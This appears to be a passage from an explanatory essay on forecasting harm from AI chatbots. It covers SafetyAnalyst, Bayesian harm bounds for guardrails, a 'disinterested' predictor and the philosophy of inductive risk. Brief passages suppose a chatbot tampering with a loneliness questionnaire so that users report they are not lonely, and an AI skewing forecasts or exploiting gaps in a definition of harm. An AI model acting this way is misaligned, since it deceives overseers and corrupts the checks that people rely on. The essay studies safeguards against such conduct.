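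SafetyAnalyst averaged 81.2 across five benchmarks. WildGuard, the best of the other specialised moderation systems with a full set of results, averaged 71.7, and GPT-4, which is not specialised for moderation, averaged 81.6. Nearly all of SafetyAnalyst's lead over WildGuard comes from SORRY-Bench, which supplied more than half of the requests and includes some in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil that WildGuard failed to catch. WildGuard did better on three of the other four benchmarks and was faster, taking 0.22 seconds per request compared with 6.12 for SafetyAnalyst. All of these systems date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is a poor guide to how SafetyAnalyst would compare with current models.

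A high F1 score means the program reproduces the labels "harmful" and "harmless". So the result is good evidence that one can break a verdict into effects and weights without losing much accuracy in predicting it. Nobody checked whether the listed effects would occur, so the result isn't evidence that they would.

Some of the fitted weights are odd. Defamation got the highest weight of any category, ahead of harm to children and self-harm, a ranking few communities would choose. Benefits counted only 7.59% as much as harms. Low-likelihood effects and minor harms counted for almost nothing, while significant, substantial and major harms all counted equally.

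The team uses the example of a request to explain how phishing scams work. The largest harm, a highly likely one from deception, added 0.21 to the score, and two medium-likelihood financial harms added 0.07 each. The three largest benefits, all from people learning to recognise scams, subtracted 0.13 each. With smaller effects included, the total was −0.05, just low enough to count as safe. The 0.13 for each benefit seems inconsistent with counting benefits at 7.59% of harms, unless the two figures are on different scales. A community that gave slightly less weight to benefits would have refused the request.

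### What people made of the machine's forecasts

Li and colleagues tested the quality of the lists of effects separately from whether the scores match the labels. They recruited 126 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and showed them effects that the models had generated. The participants judged whether the reply would plausibly affect the stated person or group, and whether the stated effect was plausible. They then said whether the labels for likelihood, extent and immediacy were reasonable. The table gives the share of favourable answers, excluding participants who were unsure.

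| Feature | SafetyAnalyst | Range for the five larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Person or group affected | 76.5% | 67.7–76.1% |
| Harmful effect | 54.4% | 55.0–72.1% |
| Extent of harm | 70.0% | 68.4–82.1% |
| Likelihood of harm | 73.4% | 67.7–79.9% |
| Immediacy of harm | 76.5% | 74.7–80.6% |
| Beneficial effect | 56.1% | 49.3–65.5% |
| Extent of benefit | 59.8% | 57.1–68.4% |
| Likelihood of benefit | 65.9% | 59.9–78.1% |
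| Immediacy of benefit | 74.2% | 67.0–79.4% |

Li and colleagues describe this as broad agreement, which seems generous for the effects themselves. Participants found nearly half of SafetyAnalyst's harms implausible, even though "somewhat plausible" counted as agreement. Agreement on likelihood was higher, but participants saw the machine's label before they answered, and the "low" label covered anything from 0 to 30%. People who expected a 2% chance of harm and people who expected 25% could both have called it reasonable.

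The table also can't show why people objected. The published rates don't divide participants by their values, so the roughly 30% who rejected a severity label may have expected a different outcome, or expected the same one and thought it less serious.

The verdicts depend on the likelihood labels. Shuffling these labels at random among effects lowered the F1 score on WildJailbreak from 88.8 to 76.6. Shuffling the extent labels made no real difference, as expected, since three of the four extents carry the same weight.

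Some of the program's mistakes are forecasting errors. It listed no physical harm to infants from a post urging parents to give honey to babies under 12 months old, although honey is a known cause of botulism at that age. Changing the weights cannot fix this error because the harm is missing from the list. Other outputs count as errors only because they disagree with the benchmark. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for help understanding self-harm without advocating it, and they think communities could reasonably differ about whether to answer.

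### Where values come back in

The weights are supposed to hold all the values, but several value judgements affect the list before anyone sets a weight.

Severity is the most obvious of these. The language model classifies harms as "significant" or "substantial" using definitions that refer partly to facts, such as whether the harm is reversible, and partly to damage to a person's quality of life. Ana and Ben would disagree about the quality of life of a contented user with few friends. A community can change how much "substantial" harms count, but not which harms the model classifies as substantial. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), which proposes a way to evaluate chatbots' advice for particular users, has a similar difficulty. Its scoring guide separates the likelihood that the advice will harm this user from the "objective severity" of the harm, as if severity were also a matter of fact.

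The list of possible harms also contains value judgements. Li and colleagues based its 15 types on the work of two moral philosophers, Bernard Gert and John Rawls. Both looked for goods that people would want whatever else they valued, so their work is a sensible place to start if the aim is to serve people who disagree. But the list includes "unjustified" restrictions on movement and speech, so somebody must first decide which restrictions are justified. It also includes damage to a person's reputation. If a chatbot helps a journalist expose a fraud, the damage to the fraudster's reputation is therefore classed as a harm, even though many people would consider it just.

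Li and colleagues say that the fitted weights measure the values of whoever labelled WildJailbreak, whether people or language models. They suspect, for example, that the weight on benefits is low because the labels gave too little credit to helpfulness. The weights probably do reflect the labellers' values in part, but they also reflect errors in the forecasts. Suppose the language model often lists far-fetched harms and rates their likelihood "low". Those harms will appear for harmless requests too, so the fitting will give them almost no weight, even if the labellers care a great deal about small chances of disaster. A near-zero weight on low-likelihood harms therefore doesn't show that anyone considers such harms unimportant.

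The score adds up every item on the list, so it depends on how finely the model divides those items. For harmful requests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named 22 affected people and groups on average, and Gemini 1.5 Pro named about 11. If one model lists "parents" and "families" where another lists only "families", the same harm may count twice. The equal weights in Denver had the same problem, because serious injury and harm to bystanders turned out to be almost the same dimension.

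Adjustable weights can still be useful. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) tested a scoring rule for chatbot replies that also has readable weights. The researchers changed selected weights, trained a model on the replies that the new rule selected, and checked how the model's behaviour changed. One weight mostly controlled political lean, and another mostly controlled the balance between helpfulness and harmfulness. The researchers had expected the two to interact somewhat, because they think political content and judgements about harm are related in substance. The result is encouraging for steering models by their weights, provided that the weights apply to the things people disagree about.

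### A world model and a safety specification

Bengio's approach starts from a proposal called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes three components. A *world model* predicts how an AI system's actions will affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are unacceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification, and may give its guarantee as an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

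The world model handles forecasting, and the specification expresses values. The two are not completely separate, because the values in the specification determine which effects the world model has to predict, though they needn't distort the predictions. If the specification for the companion chatbot doesn't mention friendship, for example, an adequate world model could leave out the users' friends.

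Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) work on the verifier in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They treat harm as an event *H* that either happens or doesn't, without choosing among the formal definitions of harm that others have proposed. They ask how to limit the probability of *H* when we don't know which theory of the world is true.

The system they describe keeps a stock of theories, each of which gives probabilities for what one might observe. It starts with a *prior* probability for each theory and revises it as data come in, using Bayes' rule:

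$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau) \prod_{z \in D} P_\tau(z)$$

Here $P(\tau)$ is the prior probability of theory $\tau$, and $P_\tau(z)$ is the probability that the theory gave to an observation $z$ in the data $D$. The result, $P(\tau \mid D)$, is the *posterior* probability of the theory. The formula rewards theories that gave high probabilities to what actually happened. (This simple version assumes that the observations are independent of one another.)

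Averaging the theories' predictions of harm, weighted by their posteriors, may not be safe. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain why by imagining a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If that person is in the minority in expecting harm, a vote will go the wrong way. Adopting the most pessimistic member's estimate would avoid underestimating the risk, but then one member with an implausible theory could block everything. The solution is to use the estimate of the most pessimistic member who is still reasonably credible.

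Suppose *H* is the event that more than a tenth of the companion chatbot's users stop seeing their friends within a year. The numbers are again invented.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of *H* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots leave friendships alone | 0.60 | 1% | 0.006 |
| Heavy use gradually displaces friends | 0.30 | 5% | 0.015 |
| The chatbot makes users dependent on it | 0.10 | 40% | 0.040 |

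The average probability of harm is the sum of the last column, 6.1%. The paper's first bound is instead the probability of harm under the theory with the highest product, which here is 40%. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove that after enough observations, this bound will be at least as high as the probability of harm under the true theory. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. It also requires the observations to be independent draws from an unchanging source, and conversations with a chatbot that changes its users don't meet that requirement.

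Their other main bound drops that requirement. Rank the theories from most to least probable. Keep a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of itself and every theory ranked above it. Then take the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain:

$$P(H \mid \tau^*, x) \le \max_{\tau \in \text{kept}} P(H \mid \tau, x)$$

where $\tau^*$ is the true theory and $x$ is the proposed action in its context. In the example, with $\alpha = 0.2$, the dependence theory needs a posterior of at least 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.20. It has only 0.10, so it drops out and the bound is 5%. With $\alpha = 0.05$ it stays in and the bound is 40%.

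Under the theorem, the bound holds at every moment with probability at least $1 - \delta$, as long as $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. If that prior is 0.10 and we want to be 95% sure, $\alpha$ must be below 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. In practice nobody knows which theory is true, so someone has to choose $\alpha$ without knowing how small it must be.

A bound of this kind is a deliberately cautious figure, not a forecast. The system in the example estimates a 6.1% chance of harm but reports 40% to be on the safe side. If the cautious group from the hospital case applied its 1% threshold to the 40%, it would count caution twice, once in the bound and once in the threshold. People who want to apply their own value weights need the 6.1% as well.

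### Exploding slot machines and faulty records

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the bounds in a simple simulated game. A player has up to 25 turns on a machine with ten levers, choosing one lever each turn and learning about their uncertain payoffs as it goes. If a payoff exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the game ends. The game is meant to resemble cases in which pursuing profit conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks any lever whose estimated chance of causing an explosion is too high.

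Over 10,000 games for each setting, the bound with a very small $\alpha$ blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The experiment confirms that $\alpha$ controls caution but gives little reason to prefer the bound to the average. It also involved only 1,024 possible theories, few enough for the computer to consider them all. There would be far too many realistic theories of how people respond to chatbots to do the same, and the paper lists efficient approximation among its open problems.

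Another problem remains however much data the system has. Suppose it learns about loneliness from a questionnaire. One theory predicts when users will be lonely, and another predicts when the questionnaire will record them as lonely. As long as the questionnaire works, both theories fit the data equally well. If the chatbot finds a way to make lonely people report that they aren't lonely, the theory about the questionnaire will fit the data better, even though it is the wrong one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues show that with a small enough $\alpha$, the system will very probably keep both theories under consideration until the record first fails. It could then avoid that first failure, provided that tampering with the record counts as harm under the true theory, which is for the people who define *H* to decide.

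### A forecaster with no stake in the outcome

The 1983 report on risk assessment raised the concern that officials might adjust their estimates to suit a decision they had already made. An AI system could skew its predictions in a similar way if its training rewarded it for pleasing users or for bringing about particular results. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training a forecasting system so that it has no such incentive. The system may predict the consequences of its own answers, but its reward in training must not depend on what those answers cause once people use them.

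The paper also proposes a way to handle value judgements in the training data. Most text records what somebody said, which may be false or not a factual claim, so the system would store it as a report of speech. From "Red is the best colour", it would learn that a certain person said so at a certain time. It would treat "torture is wrong" the same way, since people who disagree about the status of moral claims can still agree that someone said it. The system can then assess whether a reported factual claim is true, but the researchers offer no guarantee that it would arrive at the moral truth, if there is one.

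People therefore have to supply the values by choosing the harmful event *H*, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues state that this is a normative decision that humans should make. They think it is very difficult, because a definition with no gaps that a powerful AI system could exploit would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. They hope an imperfect definition will be enough, because the system uses *H* only to decide which answers to withhold and is not trained to prevent *H*.

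People can write *H* in ordinary language, and the system is supposed to allow for uncertainty about what they meant. Suppose the designers write that the chatbot must not cause users "to withdraw from their friends". The system might give a 50% chance that this means losing two hours of company a week and a 50% chance that it means losing touch altogether. If it estimates that the first outcome is 40% likely and the second 2% likely, its overall probability of *H* is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%.

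This is a sensible safety measure, since a dangerous reading raises the estimate even if it may not be the intended one. But the 21% combines a forecast about users with a guess about what the designers care about, so it is not the probability of any outcome that Ana and Ben could check. A defender of separation would want the 40% and the 2% reported separately, so that people could choose the reading themselves.

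### The threshold on added risk

Before releasing an answer, the system compares the probability of *H* if it gives the answer with the probability if it abstains. The comparison uses *log-odds*. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. The added risk is

$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\; \ln\frac{p_{\text{release}}}{1-p_{\text{release}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{1-p_{\text{abstain}}}\right)$$

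and the system withholds the answer if $\Delta$ reaches a limit, also called $\alpha$ but unrelated to the fraction in the earlier paper. If an answer raises the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, $\Delta$ is about 0.70.

Measuring risk relative to abstaining makes sense because it counts only the harm that the system adds. But it relies on the assumption that silence is safe. When a user mentions suicide, silence may be a companion chatbot's most dangerous option, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that such cases need a separate analysis.

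Using log-odds is harder to reconcile with weighing harms and benefits. Log-odds respond to proportional changes. An increase from 0.001% to 0.002% gives a $\Delta$ of about 0.69, while an increase from 40% to 50% gives only 0.41. With a limit of 0.5, the system would withhold the first answer, which adds one chance in 100,000 of harm, and release the second, which adds one chance in ten. (The paper rounds probabilities very close to 0 and 1 to keep the log-odds finite, so the example assumes that 0.001% is not close enough to 0 to be rounded.) For anyone who weighs outcomes by expected value, the second answer adds 10,000 times as much expected harm. The rule also ignores how useful an answer is. People who set the limit could try to allow for these problems, but no single limit will match a given set of value weights in every case.

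### What is proved and what is assumed

The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous forecasting system by accident. A system counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, using it would raise the log-odds of *H* over the whole period of use by more than a second limit, which people also choose. The theorem says that at any point in training

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

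*R* measures how common dangerous systems are before training. If all possible systems are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, *R* is the largest dangerous share in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply any group's dangerous share. If *R* were one in a million and *C* were 10, the chance of ending up with a dangerous system would be at most one in 100,000.

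The proof is short because, once we grant that *C* exists, the result is an average over the groups. The safety argument depends on both numbers being small, which the paper argues for but doesn't prove, and neither can be computed directly in practice. The paper argues that *R* is small because a system would have to make many errors that fit together to cause a disaster. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial moments for each of 100 users. If one system in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share of systems that make all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

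The researchers warn that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. The warning matters because errors of this kind are unlikely to be independent. A system that misunderstands how people become dependent on chatbots will probably misjudge most of the 10,000 moments in the same way, and such a misunderstanding is much more likely than 10,000 unrelated errors occurring together.

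The theorem's definition of danger is also narrow. It measures risk by what an ideal reasoner with the same data would expect, which may differ from what will happen. If the data come from short trials and contain no evidence of a harm that takes six months to appear, the ideal reasoner will miss it, and a system that also misses it will count as safe. The paper excludes deliberate misuse too.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave testing to future work. They state what the step that turns text into reports of speech must achieve, but they don't supply a finished algorithm for it. They describe how someone could test the claim that *R* is small by training many systems, grouping them by accuracy and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't establish it.

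### Many outcomes or one event

SafetyAnalyst would give Ana and Ben more to discuss than a design that forecasts a single event *H*, because it shows who might gain and who might lose, and lets benefits offset harms. With a single event, they would have to settle most of their disagreement before the forecasting starts, since Ben would define *H* to include the loss of friends and Ana would not. Somebody would also have to decide how many users must suffer, and how badly, for *H* to have occurred. If *H* requires 1,000 users to lose touch with their friends, a loss affecting 999 is ignored, and one affecting 100,000 is treated the same as one affecting 1,000. The two groups in the hospital case could easily use a probability of *H* because they agreed on the event and differed only over how bad it was.

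Estimating the probability of a single event, *H*, has advantages for rare disasters. A system that reports a probability can distinguish 0.3% from 4%, while SafetyAnalyst labels both "low" and its fitted weights give both almost no influence on the score. If *H* is defined precisely, people can also check later whether it happened, whereas a SafetyAnalyst score of 0.15 doesn't correspond to any event they could check.

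The two designs could be combined. People could write outcome descriptions for several events, a machine could give a probability for each combination of them, and Ana and Ben could apply their own value weights. This is the expected-value table from the companion chatbot example, with a machine filling in the probability column. It would avoid the broad likelihood labels and the need to agree on one definition of harm, but it would still need a machine that gives trustworthy probabilities. Neither SafetyAnalyst's survey of 126 people nor the slot-machine game comes close to showing that we have one.

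## The objection that forecasters must decide which errors are worse

Suppose a machine or a panel of experts could put a probability on every outcome Ana and Ben care about. According to an old argument in the philosophy of science, those probabilities would still depend on value judgements, even if nobody involved was guilty of prejudice or wishful thinking. The argument is that anyone who draws a conclusion from incomplete evidence must decide how much evidence is enough, and can't sensibly do that without considering which mistakes would be worse.

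### How sure is sure enough?

The American philosopher Richard Rudner gave the argument its classic form in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He first set aside two arguments others had made for the same conclusion, which he thought much too weak: that scientists choose their problems according to what they value, and that they have prejudices like everyone else. Defenders of neutral science could answer that choosing a problem comes before the research, and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of their work.

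Rudner argued that part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, and that is an ethical question. We should want a lot of evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison, and less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered how low a probability of an uncontrollable chain reaction the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the first atomic bomb, and why they had thought it low enough.

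Philosophers now call this *inductive risk*, the risk of error in drawing conclusions that go beyond the evidence, where different errors have different consequences. They use it to argue against the *value-free ideal*, the view that moral and political values should play no part in assessing evidence.

A defender of separation can reply that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others decide whether it is high enough. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, makes this argument using a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for monkeys but not for children, so a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the batch will fail one of them. Always applying the strictest standard would make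 the vet throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. If the scientist instead tells both of them the probability that the batch is free of live virus, each can make the right decision. Similarly, the cautious and the permissive group can both use a forecast of 4%, while the label "safe" would suit only one of them.

Rudner had anticipated the reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 4% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 4%, and must have decided that the evidence for that hypothesis was strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that this objection might defeat his own view, but thought that it couldn't save Rudner's.

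Jeffrey seems right that someone who is 4% confident that it will snow doesn't first have to accept a theory about her own confidence. But forecasts of harm usually come from trials and models rather than from consulting one's own confidence, and somebody has to decide which observations to count and which model to use. If those decisions depend on values, values have affected the probability before anyone reports it.

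### Three readings of the same slides

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) makes this case with studies of dioxin, an industrial pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year experiment on rats, which regulators later used to set limits for dioxin in the environment. Pathologists have examined the female rats' liver slides at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990. They counted very different numbers of rats with tumours.

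| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kg of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

In 1990, the seven pathologists had a new classification system that was supposed to make such judgements clearer, but they still disagreed and settled the matter by majority vote.

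Douglas argues that a pathologist in a dioxin study who can't tell whether a growth in an animal's liver is cancerous still has to choose how to classify it. If she treats borderline growths as harmless, dioxin will look safer than it may be and the public may get too little protection, but if she treats them as cancers, industry may pay for unnecessary rules. The usual remedy is to hide which animals received which dose, so that any tendency in her judgements affects all the groups alike. Hiding the doses couldn't fully work here because the two higher ones had visibly damaged the livers.

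Toxicologists then had to decide what the results meant for lower doses. None of the three readings shows a clear increase in tumours at the lowest dose, but 50 rats are too few to reveal one extra cancer per hundred rats. Some toxicologists assume that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, while others extrapolate from the measured doses down to zero, which implies that even a tiny dose carries some risk. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a safe dose permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that extrapolated to zero.

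She concludes that scientists making such choices should consider what would happen if they were wrong. In her view, values should affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but wanting something to be true is not a reason to believe it.

The dioxin case shows that choices inside a study can matter enormously, but it is weaker evidence that scientists need values to make those choices. Douglas doesn't show that the pathologists' values explain their different counts, and the 1990 team was using different categories. Part of the disagreement also disappears when we compare each team's count with its own count for the undosed rats. By this measure, tumours at the second-highest dose were more common by 30, 35 and 16 percentage points, a roughly twofold difference that is small next to the hundredfold gap between the permitted levels.

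### One trial, two forecasts

The same problem can arise for the companion chatbot. Suppose that in a hypothetical trial, researchers ask 80 people to talk to the chatbot for two hours a day. Six months later, 9 of them have stopped meeting friends, and nobody in a comparison group has. The company expects a typical user to talk for 32 minutes a day. A forecaster must then estimate the probability that such a user will stop meeting friends within six months.

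If the risk is proportional to the time people spend talking, the answer is

$$\frac{9}{80} \times \frac{32}{120} = 3\%$$

But perhaps short chats fit easily into a day and only long ones crowd out friends, so that the risk is proportional to the square of the time. Then it is

$$\frac{9}{80} \times \left(\frac{32}{120}\right)^2 = 0.8\%$$

The trial can't tell us which extrapolation is right, because everyone in it talked for the same two hours.

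Suppose the cautious group applies its 1% threshold to each user, and the permissive group its 10% threshold. The cautious group then counts one user's loss of friends as 99 times what another user gains, and the permissive group counts it as 9 times. The permissive group would release the chatbot whether the estimated risk is 3% or 0.8%, but the cautious group would release it only at 0.8%. A forecaster who publishes only one of these estimates has in effect made the cautious group's decision. If she chose 3% because missing a harm seemed worse to her than a false alarm, she has done what Jeffrey said scientists shouldn't do.

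Publishing both figures is clearly better. The permissive group learns that it can ignore the dispute, and the cautious group learns that its decision turns on it. But the cautious group still needs to know how likely each extrapolation is to be right. If *w* is the probability that the proportional one is right, and the squared one is right otherwise, the overall risk is

$$3w + 0.8(1-w) \text{ per cent}$$

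which is above 1% whenever *w* is more than 1/11. So the group should withhold the chatbot unless it is at least 10/11 sure of the squared extrapolation. With even odds the risk is 1.9%. Setting *w* takes judgement, but apparently not moral judgement, since what bears on it is evidence, such as a trial in which people talk for half an hour.

A further difficulty is that both figures rely on the count of 9. Suppose three other participants met a friend only once in the six months, at a funeral, and the researchers counted this as meeting friends. If they had not, the count would have been 12.

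| | 9 cases | 12 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Risk proportional to time | 3% | 4% |
| Risk proportional to time squared | 0.8% | 1.07% |

With 12 cases, the cautious group would withhold the chatbot under either extrapolation, so publishing "3% or 0.8%" would have misled it about what its decision depended on. The researchers could publish all four figures, but only if they noticed that there was a question about the funeral. And ten choices with two options each would produce 1,024 figures.

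### Can formal methods remove the choices?

In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, MacGillivray (2019) accepts that values affect which risks people study and what regulators do about them, but thinks that the people who estimate risks can deal with most of this problem without using their values. He first objects that the argument from inductive risk treats risk assessment as a series of yes-or-no tests. American law once took a similar approach under the Delaney Clause, which barred any food additive that caused cancer from counting as safe, whatever the dose. The rule became unworkable as scientists found more carcinogens in food than anyone had expected, some much more potent than others. Regulators now mostly ask how large a risk is, and risk assessors can answer with a number, without accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

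Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, agree that this works against narrow versions of the argument, but they think the argument applies to any report that goes beyond the evidence, including a report of a probability. A forecaster can choose how many of the ways she might be wrong to consider, and how precisely to state her answer. An answer of "somewhere between 0 and 50%" is safe but useless, while "1.9%" is more helpful but easier to get wrong. Hicks and colleagues argue that there is no formula for balancing being informative against avoiding error.

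MacGillivray argues that forecasters who are unsure of their own probabilities can average over the possibilities, as we did to get 1.9%, and also say how far new data would probably move the result. He also thinks analysts often don't have to choose between models. They can use several and show how the estimate depends on each choice, sometimes by drawing a tree with a branch for every option. The table of four figures is a small tree of this kind.

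Analysts can also use *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing an assumption to see how much the result changes. Suppose the risk from the chatbot is proportional to time raised to the power *k*. The forecast is 3% with *k* = 1 and 0.8% with *k* = 2, and it falls below 1% once *k* exceeds about 1.83. The cautious group therefore needs to find out whether *k* is above that value. MacGillivray warns against changing only one assumption at a time when errors may be connected. In this example, counting 12 cases raises the value *k* must exceed to about 2.05.

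MacGillivray wants the estimates from this process to go into a formal decision analysis, where people state their values openly. Jeffrey had the same division of labour in mind, but MacGillivray's proposal uses better tools.

Hicks and colleagues reply that people still have to decide how to use the tools. An analyst who uses several models must decide which ones, and how many. Someone might propose that the first few minutes of chatting cause most of the harm, so that the risk grows with the square root of time. That model gives 5.8%, and including it with equal weight raises the average from 1.9% to 3.2%. Someone else might propose that chatting for less than an hour a day is harmless. Including that model instead lowers the average to about 1.3%. Sensitivity analysis has the same difficulty, because the analyst must choose which assumptions to vary and how far. The analyst must also decide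 when to stop, because there is always another source of error to check.

MacGillivray concedes much of this. He says that analysts can rarely characterise every uncertainty formally, and that their effort should suit the scale of the problem. But deciding how much effort a problem deserves requires some idea of what is at stake, so this concession allows value judgements into the analysis.

His better argument is that how harmful an error is depends on what people do with the estimate. Governments can respond to flood risk by building levees, planning evacuations or resettling a whole town. Overestimating the risk might do little harm if it leads to a better evacuation plan, but a lot if it leads to resettlement. An analyst who adjusted her estimate for the harm of mistakes would need a different estimate for each policy. She would also have to consider the people harmed by caution. MacGillivray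 complains that philosophers tend to treat overregulation as harmful only to industry, and in our example, withholding a chatbot that works would leave some people lonelier than necessary.

Hicks and colleagues reply that analysts are responsible only for consequences they can reasonably foresee. That makes the duty less daunting, but it doesn't answer Jeffrey's objection. The scientist with the polio vaccine can foresee what the doctor and the vet will do, but no single adjustment suits them both.

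Hicks and colleagues are more convincing about the choices that formal methods leave open, but they are sometimes too quick to call a choice value-laden. They say that an analyst who makes a trade-off is relying on a set of values, or at least aligning herself with one. She can use value judgements to make an open choice, but she doesn't have to. If she picked her model by tossing a coin, the result would favour some people's interests over others', but she wouldn't have relied on any values in picking it.

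### Error costs in machine learning

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, extends the argument to machine learning programs that sort cases into two classes, such as patients with and without cancer. During training, a *loss function* assigns a penalty to each mistake, and the program is adjusted to make the total penalty as low as possible. Somebody has to decide whether missing a cancer should carry a larger penalty than a false alarm, and how much larger, because the medical records don't contain that ratio. Karaca concludes that the people who build such programs must make social value judgements, and that doctors can't make all of them later, when they decide whether to use the finished program.

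This objection is hard to dispute when a program gives only a label. For example, a program might warn staff when a chatbot's user may be about to harm himself. The designers' ratio sets the probability at which the program gives a warning, just as the value weights set the threshold for release, and staff who saw only the label couldn't tell which ratio the designers had used. If the program showed them the probability, they could apply their own ratio. So the example supports Jeffrey at least as much as Rudner, and programs that can give probabilities should do so.

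A forecaster who reports probabilities still has to make choices in building the model, and Karaca describes a dispute in climate science about whether such choices involve value judgements. Eric Winsberg argues that a climate modeller may know that two ways of solving a technical problem carry different risks of error, in which case her choice between them will reflect a value judgement. Wendy Parker replies that he exaggerates how much social values influence estimates of uncertainty. Margaret Morrison accepts that such estimates are partly subjective but thinks they are still judgements about the evidence.

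Justin Biddle has applied similar arguments to software that predicts recidivism, or whether someone will offend again. Overestimating the risk can keep a person in prison who would have harmed nobody, and underestimating it can lead to a crime against a stranger. Here too, a program that gives a probability leaves that trade-off to the judge. But giving a probability doesn't settle what the probability refers to. A program trained on arrest records predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes. A well-calibrated forecast of arrest could still badly mislead a judge who took it for a forecast of crime.

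Gabbrielle Johnson goes further, arguing that machine-learning algorithms can't be free of values even in principle, because data alone never determine what to conclude and something else has to fill the gap. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, thinks some arguments of this kind reach their conclusion too quickly. Machine-learning textbooks give many reasons for preferring one algorithm to another that seem to be about learning from data, not ethics or politics. The chatbot trial has a gap of this sort, since its results fit both 3% and 0.8%. Research on other products might show that long sessions displace friends far more than short ones do, which would give people a reason to prefer 0.8% that they could accept whatever their values. Sterkenburg still thinks engineers inevitably make some value judgements when they turn such reasons into a working system.

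He also uses the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between values that cause a choice and values that serve as reasons for it. Values are among the causes of practically every study, because somebody thought the study worth doing, so their presence as causes is uninteresting. Suppose the company's scientists settle on 0.8% because their employer wants to release the chatbot, and defend it by citing research on other products. Their motive is a good reason to check the research carefully, but whether the figure is justified depends on what the research shows.

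### Should values set the standard of evidence at all?

*Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) disputes both premises of the argument from inductive risk: that scientific standards can't settle how much evidence is enough, and that social values may legitimately settle it.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç answer the claim about scientific standards by discussing the cut-offs for statistical significance. Critics call these cut-offs arbitrary, partly because they vary so much between fields. Uygun Tunç and Tunç reply that they vary for good scientific reasons, such as the size of typical samples and the share of tested hypotheses that turn out to be true. Economists and psychologists with opposed politics use the same 5% cut-off. Nobody can show that 5% is exactly right, but values wouldn't give an exact figure either. A researcher worried about missing a drug's link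 to breast cancer might raise the cut-off to 9%, but she would find it just as hard to explain why it shouldn't be slightly higher.

They also deny that uncertainty about probabilities leads to an endless regress. Researchers can put limits on random error and use control groups and replications to look for bias. Nobody can fairly blame them for kinds of error that no one yet knows about.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç question the premise that values may settle the matter by asking how far values may move the standard of evidence. If researchers relax it enough, they can find support for almost anything. One team used loose statistics to support the claim that listening to a Beatles song makes people younger. They argue that there has to be a limit, because otherwise values can produce whatever conclusion people want, and that if concern for the truth sets that limit, we are back at the value-free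 ideal.

This dilemma is less decisive than it looks, because concern for the truth could rule out most answers and still leave several. In our trial, it rules out a forecast of 50% for the typical user, but not 3% or 0.8%. Uygun Tunç and Tunç would probably say that researchers should then suspend judgement and collect more data, since scientific disagreements often fade as evidence accumulates. That is good advice when researchers can wait decades for an answer, but a company that plans to release its chatbot next month will decide whether or not researchers suspend judgement.

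Defenders of the separation argue more convincingly, as Isaac Levi did in the 1960s, that what the evidence supports and what to do about it are separate questions. A government can act on weak evidence because the stakes are high, without anyone pretending that the evidence is strong. Defenders also argue that people who let their worries about a risk alter their estimate of it will manage the risk badly.

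Suppose a third group thinks that one user losing their friends is 49 times as bad as another user's gain is good, so its threshold is 2%. It would release the chatbot at the averaged forecast of 1.9%. But a forecaster who especially wants to avoid missing a harm might publish only the 3%, and the group would then withhold the chatbot. It would be counting caution twice, as in the example of the 40% bound, but this time without knowing it.

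### Which question, how precisely, and what answer

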